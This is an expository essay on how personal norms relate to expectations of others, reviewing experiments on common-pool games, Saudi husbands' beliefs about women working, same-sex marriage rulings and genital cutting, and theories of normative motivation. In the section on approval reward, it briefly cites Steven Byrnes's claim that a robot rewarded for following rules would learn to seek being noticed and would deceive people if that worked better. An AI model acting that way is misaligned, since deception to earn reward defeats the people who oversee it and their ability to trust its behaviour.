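In these games personal norms had the largest weight, and material payoff had the smallest in three of the four treatments. The weights on personal norms and normative expectations were significantly larger than in the common-pool games without a message. Personal norms also changed less in response to what people did and saw. Gavrilets and colleagues suggest that these differences arose because a fair share was obvious and because participants could lose everything.

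Participants' beliefs about what others thought right depended much more on their own view than on what they had seen others do, so the causal path ran largely from the personal norm to the normative expectation. The motive-plus-belief claim requires an influence in the opposite direction, and the model has no direct term for one. In the equation for $y'$, the personal norm moves towards the person's own conduct, other people's conduct and the authority's message, but not towards the normative expectation $\tilde y$. The estimates therefore do not measure how far people think something right because they believe that others do.

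Personal norms also changed in the collective-risk games. When the risk started high and then fell, people contributed less, and the amounts they thought it right to give fell too. But as with saving water in Bogotá, someone who held constantly to a principle such as giving more when the danger is greater would also have changed her answer.

### Averages and individuals

Individual weights varied widely around the average. Gavrilets and colleagues sorted participants by their estimated weights. In the common-pool games with a message, only 22 of 142 people in Spain and 20 of 103 in China acted mainly on their personal norm. Another 44 in Spain mostly followed what they expected others to do, and no single factor dominated for the rest. In the collective-risk games, which had no message, 190 of the 541 participants acted mainly on their personal norm.

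The daily message became the strongest influence on what people said was right, but it also greatly reduced the weight of personal norms in their decisions. The people who adopted the message most readily often paid little attention to their personal norm when they acted. Among those who acted mainly on their norm, the message was the main influence on that norm for 7 of 22 in Spain and 4 of 20 in China, compared with 74 of 120 and 61 of 83 among everyone else. People can easily change an opinion they don't intend to act on, so a survey that found a shift in personal norms after such a campaign could greatly overstate the campaign's effect.

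In Spain, the message did not change the average amount that people extracted, but two groups reacted to it in opposite ways. Before the game, participants had sorted balls into two buckets. The rule was to use the blue bucket, but the yellow one paid twice as much per ball. Those who had mostly obeyed the rule extracted less when they saw the message, while those who had mostly broken it extracted more than similar people who saw no message.

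Nineteen participants in Spain and nine in China complied with the message at first, but later extracted much more than average. Gavrilets and colleagues call them conditional compliers, and think they stopped complying when they saw that others were not. In Spain, their personal norms (how much they thought it was right to extract) also rose, enough to produce a visible step in the average for everyone who saw the message. Without them, that average would have settled at 15.7 instead of 17.2.

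Conditional compliers closely resemble the conditional followers in Bicchieri's theory, and the weighted sum describes them badly. In a weighted sum, a strong normative expectation can make up for a weak empirical one, but Bicchieri's followers need both. The sum also changes gradually with what others do, but conditional compliers changed abruptly, as they would if each had a threshold.

### People who kept the same personal norm

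Some participants, whom Gavrilets and colleagues call stubborn, changed their stated personal norm (their view of what was right) no more than twice during the whole experiment.

| Game | Stubborn participants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Common pool, Spain, no message | 32 of 141 | 23% |
| Common pool, Spain, message | 16 of 142 | 11% |
| Common pool, China, no message | 9 of 123 | 7% |
| Common pool, China, message | 19 of 103 | 18% |
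| Collective risk, 2018 | 79 of 264 | 30% |
| Collective risk, 2020 | 80 of 277 | 29% |

The paper concludes that the message increased the number of stubborn people, but by these counts it did so only in China, and the number halved in Spain.

Stubborn people are the obvious candidates for having values that don't depend on expectations, since they kept their view while watching others act against it. Without a message, their personal norm was about 15 in both countries, close to the best amount for the group. In Spain, they gave this view a lot of weight and extracted less than other participants. The nine stubborn participants in China extracted about as much as everyone else, because they acted mostly on their expectations.

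When a message from an authority recommended an amount, stubborn participants adopted that amount as their norm and kept it. In the collective-risk games, they settled on about 50, the fair share. They typically contributed less than others because they were unwilling to make up for people who gave too little.

The statistical method is weakest for people whose personal norms hardly vary. The researchers could not estimate the direct weight of a message that never varied, and they face nearly the same problem here. If someone always gives 15 as her personal norm and always extracts 16, the researchers cannot tell from her data whether she is following that norm or has some other constant reason to extract about that much.

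### Why a large weight does not prove independence

Both $\alpha_1$ and $\beta_1$ were significantly above zero, so participants' personal norms moved towards what they did themselves and what they saw others do. By the third week, a participant's norm partly reflected the conduct she had observed in the first two. The weight $B_1$ therefore includes that influence as part of the effect of her own view.

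This hidden influence is large in the invented example. If the mother had seen the other parents smack one more time that month, she would smack 0.16 more times the next month. Her empirical expectation would account for 0.06 of this increase, her normative expectation for 0.02 and her personal norm for 0.08. Half of the effect of the other parents' behaviour would therefore look like the effect of her own moral view, even though her empirical expectation has a substantial direct weight of 0.3.

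The estimates are also mostly correlational. The experiments varied the message and the level of risk, but not people's expectations or personal norms. Someone who has already decided to extract 22 points may report a personal norm of 20 to make the decision look better. In the common-pool games, participants stated their norm just before they chose. In the collective-risk games, the order was random and did not significantly affect contributions. This suggests that answering the questions first did not change people's choices, but they could still have adjusted their answers to fit a choice they had already made or planned.

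A personal norm about points in an unfamiliar game differs from a conviction about hitting children. Participants had to form the norm about points on the day they started, so it is not surprising that many revised it within weeks. A conviction held since childhood may be much harder to change, but a parent also has decades for small influences to accumulate. We cannot learn from an experiment of 28 or 35 days which of these two effects matters more.

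A strict version of the motive-plus-belief claim implies that a personal norm has no weight of its own once we account for the person's expectations, but in these games it had a large weight. However, the researchers asked only about the expectations of five strangers, and a participant's reference network may have been parents or teachers instead.

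## What changes when beliefs about other people are corrected

In the Spanish and Chinese games, expectations and personal norms changed together for weeks, but the researchers never changed expectations alone. A sharper test is to tell some people the truth about what others do or think, tell the rest nothing, and then compare the two groups. If the groups differ only in conduct, a false belief was sustaining the old conduct. If they also differ in their own views of what is right, expectations influence personal norms too. The test requires people who are mistaken about what others do or think, as people often are on moral questions.

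### How a norm can outlive its support

Many of the US adults who backed a ban on physical punishment in schools denied that most other adults would back it. This looks like pluralistic ignorance. It may seem odd that this mistake can last, since each supporter's own opinion is some evidence against it.

In the Hear This Idea interview *Cristina Bicchieri on Social Norms and the Grammar of Society*, Bicchieri explains why mistaken beliefs about other people last. She imagines a difficult lecture where nobody asks a question. Each confused student keeps quiet to avoid embarrassment, but assumes the others are quiet because they understand. People tend to attribute their own behaviour to the situation and other people's behaviour to what those people want. Bicchieri gives student drinking at Princeton as a real example. Most students surveyed did not want to drink so much in the evening, but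 felt they had to because everybody else seemed to enjoy it.

The same mistake can spread across a country. In 1968, most white Americans greatly overestimated how many other white Americans supported racial segregation (cited in Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020, *Misperceived Social Norms*).

The economist Timur Kuran introduced a related idea, preference falsification, which means publicly expressing a preference one doesn't privately hold because of what is socially acceptable. Unlike pluralistic ignorance, which is a mistake that many people share, preference falsification can involve just one person and doesn't require anyone to be mistaken. For example, the citizens of a dictatorship might all know that everyone hates the dictator and still cheer him, because the police arrest anyone who doesn't. But falsification often produces pluralistic ignorance, because people who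 hide their opinions mislead others.

Bicchieri's example of the veil shows how people can misjudge what others approve of. Suppose all 100 women in a neighbourhood wear one, 30 proudly and 70 only because they fear punishment. A reluctant woman sees 99 other veils and cannot tell the proud wearers from the frightened ones. If she takes every veil as a sign of approval, she will think she is almost alone, and other reluctant women will make the same mistake when they see her veil. Taking the veil off in private will not correct the mistake, because nobody else sees it.

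Honest conversation could correct mistaken beliefs about other people's opinions. Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed 703 married Saudi men in 2020 about whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. Men who often discussed the subject with male friends and relatives misjudged other men's opinions only slightly on average, while those who rarely discussed it misjudged them badly. This may be because talking corrects mistakes, but a man who thinks his opinion is unpopular also has a reason to avoid the subject. If both are true, the mistaken beliefs discourage the conversations that would correct them.

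### How one person can decide the outcome

Even people who see each other's conduct accurately can be stuck with a practice that most of them would give up. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in *Threshold models of collective behavior* (1978) with an example about rioting that applies equally to smacking.

Imagine a town with 100 parents who all smack their children. Each has a threshold, which is the number of parents who must have stopped before she will stop too. One parent has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. If $F(r)$ is the number of parents whose threshold is $r$ or lower, and $r_t$ is the number who have stopped by week $t$, then

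$$r_{t+1}=F(r_t)$$

In the first week, the parent with a threshold of 0 stops smacking. This leads the parent with a threshold of 1 to stop, and once those two have stopped, so does the parent with a threshold of 2. After 100 weeks, nobody smacks.

If the parent with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first parent would still stop, but no one would be willing to be the second, so 99 parents would go on smacking. The average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51. A visitor who later compared the two towns would probably conclude that their values were very different, although 99 of the 100 parents in one town have an exact counterpart in the other.

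In the town that is stuck, a false rumour could start the change that the first parent's example did not. If everyone believed that two parents had stopped, three would be willing to stop, then four, and eventually all of them. The rumour would become true without any change in the parents' thresholds. An accurate report that only one parent had stopped would have no effect.

A threshold model can explain almost any outcome if the researcher chooses the thresholds afterwards, and Jacobs discussed the same objection to stable tastes. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by controlling how many people push for change. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Damon Centola and colleagues put people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. Members met in pairs, saw a picture of a face and earned money if they both typed the same name for it. Once a group had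 settled on a name, the researchers had a committed minority always use the same alternative name. Most members switched to the new name when this minority made up about 25% or more of the group, but not when it was smaller, and in one case adding a single person to the minority changed the outcome.

Names for faces are only conventions in Bicchieri's sense, so the experiment shows that a population can tip when empirical expectations change. The 25% figure depends on the game's rewards and on how much of the past its players remember, so there is little reason to expect the same figure for smacking.

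### Saudi husbands and their neighbours

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott corrected beliefs about a real moral question. In October 2017 they recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same area. On average, each man knew 15 of the other 29 in his group. Husbands usually had the final say on whether their wives worked, and few wives worked outside the home.

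The men answered anonymously on their phones, and 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. On average they guessed that only 63% of their group would agree, and 72% of them guessed too low, even though the closest guess in each group won a $20 gift card. The researchers then showed a randomly chosen half of the men how their group had really answered. After that, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Three to five months later, interviewers reached 381 of the men by phone.

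| Outcome | Not told | Told the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Wife had since applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had since had an interview for such a job | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife now worked outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Would sign his wife up for driving lessons | 65.3% | 76.4% |
| Average guess of neighbours' support for women working | 43.9% | 56.6% |

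All these differences are statistically significant except the one in actual employment, which the study was too small to measure well. The information raised sign-ups from 21.4% to 33.5% among men who had guessed too low, but had no significant effect among those who had guessed too high. We would expect this pattern if the corrected belief caused the change, although the difference between the two effects is not statistically significant.

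The random assignment matters because people sometimes adjust their beliefs about others to excuse what they want to do. Bicchieri describes an experiment in which people judged whether most earlier players of a dice game had cheated. Those who did not know they would play themselves said that most had been honest. Those who knew they would play next, and could cheat without detection, mostly said that the majority had cheated, and then cheated in large numbers. A survey would show that people who expect cheating cheat more, but partly because wanting to cheat leads people to believe that others do. In Riyadh, a random draw decided who learned the truth, so the husbands' wishes cannot explain the difference between the groups.

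The median guess in the main experiment was 67%, so the typical man already believed that most of his group agreed with him, but he overestimated the size of the minority that didn't. "Pluralistic ignorance", the term Bursztyn and colleagues use, therefore doesn't quite fit these men. On average, they thought that 37% of their group opposed women's work when only 13% did, almost three times the true share. A husband who dislikes gossip may worry more about the number of critics than about who is in the majority.

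The results also differ from those of Bicchieri and Xiao's dictator game, where messages about what others thought right had no effect if they conflicted with messages about what others did. The Saudi men were told only about others' opinions, and this changed what they did even though they could see that few wives worked outside the home. The most likely reason for the difference is that the dictators were anonymous, while neighbours notice when a man's wife goes out to work.

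This is strong evidence that expectations affect conduct, but it does not show whether they affected the men's personal norms, because the researchers did not ask for the men's own opinions again after the correction. Most of the men had supported women's work from the start, so their conduct probably moved towards a view they already held. Among the 65 who had opposed it, the sign-up rate rose by 10.9 percentage points from 10.7%, but with so few men the rise could easily be due to chance. If it was real, the information may have changed their minds, or they may have cared enough about their reputation to act against an opinion they still held.

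Most men who learned the truth still took the gift card. Some had wives who already worked, usually from home, and a man can think that women should be allowed to work without wanting his own wife to. The longer-term effects are harder to interpret than the sign-ups because more of the informed men's wives had access to the job service, and that access alone may have led to some of the applications. Bursztyn and colleagues accept that they cannot separate this from the effect of the changed beliefs. But they point out that months later the men still believed more of their neighbours supported women working, and that the service cannot explain the answers about driving lessons.

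In a second experiment, a Saudi survey company offered about 300 female job-seekers a day's work as interviewers, either by phone from home or in a shopping mall for 20% more pay. It told some of them that 82% of young married men in a national survey thought women should be allowed to work outside the home. This raised the share who chose the mall from 18% to about 33%, and the share who turned up to work there from 15% to about 26%. These figures come from the company's records, whereas the follow-up results in the first experiment rely on what husbands said about their wives.

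*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely replicated this misjudgement using two of the same questions. But the pattern was markedly different for questions about how women's work affects the family. People can therefore underestimate support for a general right and still judge other opinions on the same subject differently, so campaigners need to find out which beliefs are mistaken before trying to correct them.

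### A court ruling that moved perceptions

In June 2015, the US Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide. *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (Tankard and Paluck, 2017) followed 1,063 people through five surveys before and after the ruling. Afterward, participants thought more Americans supported same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes did not change. A separate dataset, with different respondents before and after the ruling, showed the same pattern. According to Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*, the surveys covered about five months, and both liberals and conservatives raised their estimates of public support.

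If people's attitudes to same-sex marriage were only estimates of what others expect, those attitudes should have changed when perceived support rose sharply. A defender of the motive-plus-belief claim could reply that no one's reference network is Americans as a whole. A churchgoer in Alabama, for example, may have learned something about the country without learning anything about her congregation. This reply is fair, but it makes the claim harder to test with national surveys.

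An experiment that Tankard and Paluck ran before the ruling had a different result. Princeton SPIA's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017) explains that some participants read that the Court would probably rule in favour of same-sex marriage, and others that it would probably rule against it. Those who expected a favourable ruling perceived more public support and expressed more favourable attitudes themselves. Expectations may therefore change personal attitudes after all, or participants may have given answers in keeping with the one clear message they had just read, whereas in ordinary life they heard from both sides for months. The surveys seem the better guide to the actual ruling's effects, though they could not compare people who learned of it with similar people who did not.

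Neither result says much about conduct. Tankard and Paluck note that perceived norms guide behaviour, but they take this from other research.

Eugene Ofosu and colleagues (2019) did find attitudes changing with the law when they compared states that legalised same-sex marriage at different times. Anti-gay bias was already declining, and it declined faster in states that legalised same-sex marriage on their own. But in the 15 states that had not done so before the Supreme Court ruling, bias rose immediately afterwards, according to McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in the U.S*. Eric Hehman, a co-author, told Inverse that their data could not explain this backlash and that he suspected it had since faded. An earlier study of surveys from before and after legalisation, summarised in the Williams Institute's *The Effect of Same-Sex Marriage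 Policy on Mass Attitudes* (2016), found greater approval of gay men and lesbians and no large or lasting backlash.

These findings need not contradict Tankard and Paluck's. Ofosu and colleagues measured bias against gay people, which differs from opposition to same-sex marriage, and they could follow slow changes that would hardly show up in five months. Attitudes may also have influenced the laws, since states where opinion was changing fastest were probably the most likely to legalise same-sex marriage. Hehman himself thinks attitudes and legislation may reinforce each other.

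The backlash is harder to explain by expectations alone. If the ruling convinced people in those 15 states that the country had become more accepting, and they wanted to meet the country's expectations, their bias should have fallen. They may instead have felt that outsiders were imposing a law on their local culture, as the study suggests in a passage quoted by Courthouse News. If so, they learned what other Americans thought and moved away from it, which means that either their reference network was not the country as a whole or the ruling offended a value of their own.

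### Genital cutting in Sudan and Ethiopia

Development agencies spend millions of dollars a year on ending female genital cutting, and many of their programmes are based on a theory about expectations. According to the theory, families cut their daughters so that the girls can marry, and a family that stopped alone would hurt its daughters' chances of marriage. Efferson, Vogt and colleagues tested the predictions of a simple version of this theory in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, a manuscript of a study published in 2015.

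In their model, families meet at random to arrange marriages. A marriage is worth $b$ to a family, and cutting costs it $c$, which includes the girl's pain and the danger to her health. A marriage succeeds only if both families cut or neither does. If a share $q$ of families cut, the expected payoffs are

$$\text{cutting: } qb-c,\qquad \text{not cutting: } (1-q)b$$

These are equal when

$$q=\frac{b+c}{2b}$$

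With $b=10$ and $c=2$, the tipping point is 60%. If 70% of families cut, cutting is worth 5 and not cutting is worth 3, so more families will start cutting. If only 50% cut, the payoffs are reversed and the practice will disappear. Many programmes therefore try to persuade enough families to give up cutting at the same time, then hold a public festival where those families announce their decision, hoping the rest will see that cutting has fallen below the tipping point.

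The model predicts that either almost every family in a community will cut its daughters or almost none will. To check this, Efferson and colleagues needed better evidence than parents' answers, because parents know what government and aid workers want to hear. They studied about 2,300 girls who started primary school in 2013 in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Families there put henna on a young girl's feet only when she is cut, and traces stay on her toenails for weeks. Photographers took pictures of the girls' feet, and doctors asked each girl during a routine examination whether she had been "purified", the local word for cutting.

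One community had a cutting rate of 100%. Rates in the other 44 were spread between the extremes, with no gap between high and low. Cutting and non-cutting families often lived next door to each other.

Efferson and colleagues tested whether each community contained two groups that each married only among themselves and held opposite norms about cutting. They used an implicit association test, which measures how readily people connect pictures of cut or uncut girls with positive or negative words. Two such groups should have produced two clusters of scores, but the scores of 2,260 adults formed a single cluster, with many people near the middle. Communities with more favourable associations with uncut girls also tended to have lower cutting rates. This match between attitudes and conduct would be less likely if families had been cutting their daughters only because they misjudged their neighbours.

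The study refutes the idea that the need to match one another kept all these families cutting. It doesn't show that expectations had no influence, and Efferson and colleagues stress that some families in every community said they would refuse a marriage over cutting. Granovetter's model also allows a stable mixture when families have different thresholds. Suppose that 40 families out of 100 would give up cutting whatever others did, and the other 60 would do so only after 70 had. The cutting rate would stay at 60%, even though those 60 would stop if enough others did. A festival for the 40 families who had already stopped wouldn't lower the rate. Sonja Vogt, one of the researchers, similarly warned in comments to the University of Zurich that public declarations may attract mainly families already inclined not to cut, and that the rest may cut for private reasons unrelated to being like their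 neighbours.

*The Saleema initiative in Sudan to abandon female genital mutilation* reports that 87% of Sudanese women aged 15 to 49 had undergone cutting and that 52% of women thought the practice should stop. The 87% reflects decisions that these women's parents made, in some cases more than forty years ago, so the two figures can't show whether many mothers today act against their own views. To find pluralistic ignorance, a researcher would have to compare what today's mothers think of cutting, what they believe other mothers think, and whether they have their own daughters cut.

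Myers, Gurmu and colleagues (2025) made part of this comparison in *Social clustering of preference for female genital mutilation/cutting in south-central Ethiopia*. They surveyed 5,163 adults in a rural area where cutting used to be a condition of marriage. Only 6.3% said they would want it for a daughter or daughter-in-law, and 89.7% thought people nearby would disapprove if a family arranged it. Among those who wanted it, 77.8% expected disapproval, and only 3.1% believed both that at least a tenth of local men or women wanted cutting and that people would approve of it, so Bicchieri's conditions for a social norm were rarely met.

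The people who still favoured cutting had apparently kept a preference that their community no longer shared. This is only tentative evidence of values that do not depend on expectations, for two reasons. First, people were more likely to favour cutting if those they chatted with, respected or could borrow money from did too, so a few friends may have mattered more to them than the whole community. Myers and colleagues interpret this as social influence, though a single survey cannot rule out that like-minded people became friends. Second, cutting has been illegal in Ethiopia since 2005, so some people may have hidden their support when interviewers asked them directly. In 2016, researchers who used indirect questions estimated that 22% of people in the area favoured it. Support may have fallen a lot over the next five or six years. But if people did hide their support, the survey underestimates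 it, and their neighbours may too.

Bicchieri and Marini's *Female Genital Mutilation* (2015) provides evidence on the other side. They compared African countries where cutting is practised and found that changes in its frequency were strongly related to social expectations, but found no clear link with social and economic conditions. But people usually notice when a practice declines around them, so their expectations would fall along with it even if something else had caused the decline.

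*The Seduction of Applied Conformity* (Efferson, Vogt and Fehr) describes an experiment in which a film improved Sudanese viewers' attitudes to uncut girls. Vogt and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned four 90-minute films about a Sudanese family to groups of communities and tested 7,729 people. In three of the films, relatives argue about cutting, and the fourth does not mention it. A week later, the film that covered both personal values and marriage prospects had improved attitudes by about 0.11 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with the fourth film. Seeing that local people disagree about cutting may have changed viewers' expectations, but viewers also heard the relatives' reasons. The experiment cannot separate these influences, and it measured attitudes, not whether families went on to cut their daughters.

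### Where there is no hidden majority

The strongest evidence for the behavioural claim comes from Saudi Arabia. Giving people a single accurate figure changed what husbands and job-seeking women did, and random assignment rules out most other explanations. The other studies support the claim less directly. The marriage surveys tracked beliefs and attitudes. The Sudanese data count against one popular theory of how expectations work, but they don't measure what families expected of each other.

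The Saudi result also depended on most of the men already favouring women's work, so that learning the accurate figure left them freer to act on their own view. The same method would do nothing where people correctly believe that most others disagree with them, and it could do harm where they have underestimated the opposition. Bicchieri adds that people must believe the figure. They often distrust government campaigns against child marriage or genital cutting because they suspect a hidden motive, and she thinks a message usually works better when it comes from someone in their own community.

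In 1980s New Zealand, a mother with doubts about smacking would have learned from an accurate survey that few people shared them, which might have persuaded her to keep smacking. Correcting false beliefs about other people cannot explain where her doubts came from.

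## Why people want to meet expectations

More of the Saudi husbands signed their wives up for the job service once they knew what their neighbours really thought, presumably because they cared about their neighbours' opinions. A man who did not care could have learned the same figure and done nothing. Norm-learning models such as Oldenburg and Tan's simply assume a motive, in the form of a fixed penalty for each violation. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed several motives that people might actually have. We can compare them by what each would lead someone to do when nobody is watching, and once nobody expects anything of her.

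Suppose a mother gave up smacking her son when she learned that her neighbours disapproved, although a smack would still end a tantrum. She then takes him to a remote cottage, where nobody will ever find out what she does. Some time after they return, she learns that the neighbours no longer care either way.

| Why she stopped smacking | Alone in the cottage | After the neighbours stop caring |
|---|---|---|
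| Fear of blame or hope of praise | She smacks | She smacks |
| An innate reward for approval, real or imagined | She probably refrains | She refrains only while someone she admires would mind |
| A wish to keep other people predictable | She may refrain out of habit | She has little reason to refrain |
| A rule she has internalised | She refrains | She refrains |

### Sanctions and rewards

In *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, the philosopher Daniel Kelly describes a driver who loves speed but stays under a limit of 55 miles per hour to avoid a ticket. She will drive faster if the limit rises to 80 or if she knows there are no police on the road. Kelly calls the speed limit an incentivised norm for her because she follows it only as a means to something else. The proposers in the ultimatum game who kept $8 when a coin could have been responsible for the split behaved much like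 this driver.

Psychologists usually explain social pressure as a matter of winning acceptance and avoiding punishment. Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021), in *The sense of should*, argue that this cannot be the whole explanation. People who defy expectations are often popular, so conforming is not always the best way to be liked. They also cite Adam Smith, who thought that people want to deserve approval as well as receive it, and so would not be content only to seem good.

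Their everyday examples include suppressing a cough in a quiet hallway and waiting until the end of a lecture to go to the toilet. These are weak evidence that people want to meet expectations even when they won't be punished for failing to, because a few turned heads are a mild punishment. The anonymous games in Spain and China are better evidence, because people's choices there still depended partly on what they thought was right.

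### Approval, real and imagined

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) thinks that the brain has an innate reward function that makes pain feel bad and eating when hungry feel good. He calls one part of it "Approval Reward", which makes us feel good when another person seems pleased and bad when they seem displeased. It is strongest when the two people are paying attention to each other, but it generalises to situations where the other person is absent and we only imagine what they would think.

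Byrnes contrasts this with secretly pressing a reward button whenever a robot follows a rule. He thinks the robot would learn to want to be noticed following rules, and would deceive people if that worked better. A person's brain can reward her for a thought, so she can feel proud of following a rule when she is alone. Byrnes gives the example of someone saving to buy a car in three months. He thinks she is usually already enjoying her pride in the plan, even though she seems to be giving something up now for a benefit later.

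We care much more about some people's approval than others'. Byrnes notes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds, and he calls the people whose approval we care about most "friends and idols". This would help explain why a reference network can include family and close friends but leave out the neighbours.

In the cottage, the mother would still feel some reluctance to smack, at least at first. Byrnes compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. Knowing that the spider cannot get out does not immediately stop the anxiety. The reluctance might be slight, though, and a bad enough tantrum could outweigh it.

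Byrnes also uses Approval Reward to explain which of our desires we regard as our own. A person might like both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends admire walkers and find reading embarrassing, she will see walking as something she truly wants and reading as a bad habit. Among bookish friends, it would be the other way round. Byrnes concludes that the desires people endorse are roughly "whatever kinds of desires would impress our friends and idols". If her friends and idols came to admire something else, her values could change to match, and nothing in this mechanism would make her resist the change.

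This is close to the motive-plus-belief claim, with Approval Reward as the stable motive. But Byrnes says only that endorsed desires come mostly from Approval Reward. He also proposes a separate "Sympathy Reward", which makes a friend's suffering feel bad in itself. So a mother could hate smacking because it hurts her son, whatever anyone else thinks of it.

The proposal is speculative. Byrnes attributes these rewards to small groups of neurons that, as far as he knows, nobody has yet identified. The theory is also hard to refute, because we can always say that a lone dissenter is imagining someone's approval. To test it, we would have to find out whose approval she imagines and then change her beliefs about that person. If the mother pictures an old teacher she adored, and then learns that he smacked his own children and saw nothing wrong with it, her pride in not smacking should fade, and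 if it doesn't, she has some other motive.

One reader objected that Approval Reward can explain why people follow norms, but not how they began to enforce them. Punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers take it as a sign that the punisher values honesty. If nobody had ever been punished for breaking a norm, nobody would expect approval for punishing someone who did, so nobody would start. Sympathy for victims might have first led people to punish harmful acts, but people also punish harmless ones, such as wearing the wrong clothes.

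Byrnes replied with an explanation in two steps. The first step involves no norms. Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents have to choose one. Beth's lobbying threatens to spoil Alice's evening, so Alice starts to see her as an enemy and gets angry with her. Everyone learns from many situations like this that people get angry at anyone who does things they dislike.

In the second step, people use this pattern to send a signal. Carol admires Doris, who values honesty. If Carol gets angry with Ella for lying, Doris will infer that Carol values honesty too, and Carol enjoys the approval she expects. The reader found this plausible but wanted to know how the brain comes to treat someone as a friend or an enemy, which Byrnes had not worked out in detail. Byrnes's reply also concedes the main point, since in his explanation anger over conflicting interests starts the punishment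 and approval only keeps it going.

### Keeping other people predictable

Theriault and colleagues start from the fact that the human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. They argue that the brain constantly predicts what it is about to sense, and that processing errors in these predictions takes energy. Other people are a major source of these errors, and doing what people expect is one way to make their behaviour more predictable.

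They illustrate this with two people, Amelia and Bob. Let $b_A$ and $b_B$ be what each of them does, $p_A$ Amelia's prediction of Bob's behaviour, and $p_B$ Bob's prediction of hers. Their prediction errors are

$$e_A=|b_B-p_A|,\qquad e_B=|b_A-p_B|$$

When Amelia surprises Bob, he learns something about her. His mental model $X_B$ changes, and his behaviour may change with it. If she cannot foresee how, she will predict him less accurately:

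$$e_A\propto\Delta b_B\propto\Delta X_B\propto|b_A-p_B|$$

Amelia can therefore reduce her own errors by doing what Bob predicts. Once she has learned this connection, the thought of violating his expectations makes her uneasy. Theriault and colleagues call this motive a "sense of should". Bob's natural reactions to being surprised are enough to produce it, even if he never punishes her or disapproves.

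Amelia can also use the connection to learn what Bob expects, by acting on a guess and noticing whether he becomes harder to predict. The language models in NormGym also learned mainly from their own violations, although a red X is a much clearer signal than a change in Bob's behaviour.

The same motive could help preserve unjust customs. Theriault and colleagues describe a woman who hears a sexist comment. If she objects, she may find support or face a backlash, but if she says nothing, life goes on as before. The more predictable her life is, the more she stands to lose by objecting. If the social order no longer seems stable, she and everyone else lose this reason for silence, which may be why long-standing customs sometimes collapse quickly.

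A difficulty is that $p_B$ is a prediction about what Amelia will do, not a view about what she ought to do. Suppose a mother's neighbours all know that she smacks her son, and all think it wrong. They expect her to smack him in the sense that they predict it, and expect her not to in the sense that they think she shouldn't. According to the equation, she should keep smacking him, because stopping would surprise them. Fear of blame or a wish for approval would push her to stop. Theriault and colleagues treat appropriate behaviour as behaviour that others expect, so they do not separate the empirical expectation from the normative one.

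*The epistemic value of conformity* (Tummolini and Pezzulo, 2021), a published comment, discusses the sense of should's "intrinsic fragility as an epistemic motivation". An epistemic motivation is a desire to know or predict something, which does look like a fragile basis for obligation. If the mother knows exactly how her neighbours will scold her, their scolding causes her almost no prediction error, but she may still dread it. Theriault and colleagues grant that Amelia may sometimes be able to predict how Bob will react to a surprise, but think conforming is usually the easier way to keep him predictable.

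The cottage is another hard case. If the neighbours never learn that she smacked her son there, they will not behave differently, so refraining does not make their behaviour more predictable to her. She might still feel uneasy because she has learned to associate smacking with trouble, but that unease should weaken if she repeatedly smacks him in private and nothing happens.

Theriault and colleagues do not claim to explain all of morality. They leave aside what they call "moral obligation", where someone acts on an internalised personal value, even against what others expect. In a later article, *Our brains use morality to save energy*, Theriault-Brown extends the idea to moral feelings, which he thinks enforce rules that make our behaviour predictable to ourselves as well as to others. On that version, the mother in the cottage could refrain in order to remain predictable to herself, so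 her motive would not have to depend on her neighbours' expectations.

### When a rule becomes an end in itself

Kelly quotes three definitions of internalisation. Herbert Gintis (2003) writes that people enforce internalised norms partly through "internal sanctions, including shame, guilt and loss of self-esteem". Joseph Henrich and Jean Ensminger (2014) say that such norms become "ultimate ends, goals, or values in themselves". Sergey Gavrilets and Peter Richerson (2017) say that following the norm becomes "an end in itself", and no longer only a way to achieve other goals or avoid social sanctions.

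The definitions differ slightly. Under Gintis's, a mother could refrain from smacking just because she wants to avoid feeling guilty, so the rule would still be a means to an end. Under the other two, she wants to follow the rule for its own sake. But all three imply that she would refrain in the cottage, because she would still want to avoid guilt or follow the rule there.

Kelly describes internalisation as storing a rule in a "norm system", a set of mental processes for picking up rules, following them and punishing those who break them. A stored rule affects behaviour automatically, so a person often has to make an effort not to follow it. Someone can know a rule without being moved by it, as a scholar may know the customs of ancient Sparta. Kelly distinguishes both cases from avowed norms, which people adopt deliberately, such as a resolution to write in a journal every day. A mother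 who reads about the effects of smacking and resolves never to do it has adopted an avowed norm, perhaps without considering what her neighbours expect.

It is less clear what gives an internalised rule its power to motivate. Kelly sets out four possible views:

- **Basic emotions.** The norm system attaches each rule to an emotion such as anger, disgust or shame. A mother who sees a stranger smack a child gets angry, and her anger drives her to object.
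- **Multiple building blocks.** The system can also draw on desires, preferences and other mental systems, such as children's tendency to imitate. Imitation could easily explain why people follow a rule, but not so easily why they punish those who break it, so the two motives may have different sources.
- **Basic affect.** Emotions are themselves built from simpler feelings of pleasantness, unpleasantness and arousal, and so are normative motives. Kelly mentions the work of Theriault and colleagues as an early application of this view.
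- **Basic normative motivation.** The norm system has a motivating force of its own and does not need to borrow one.

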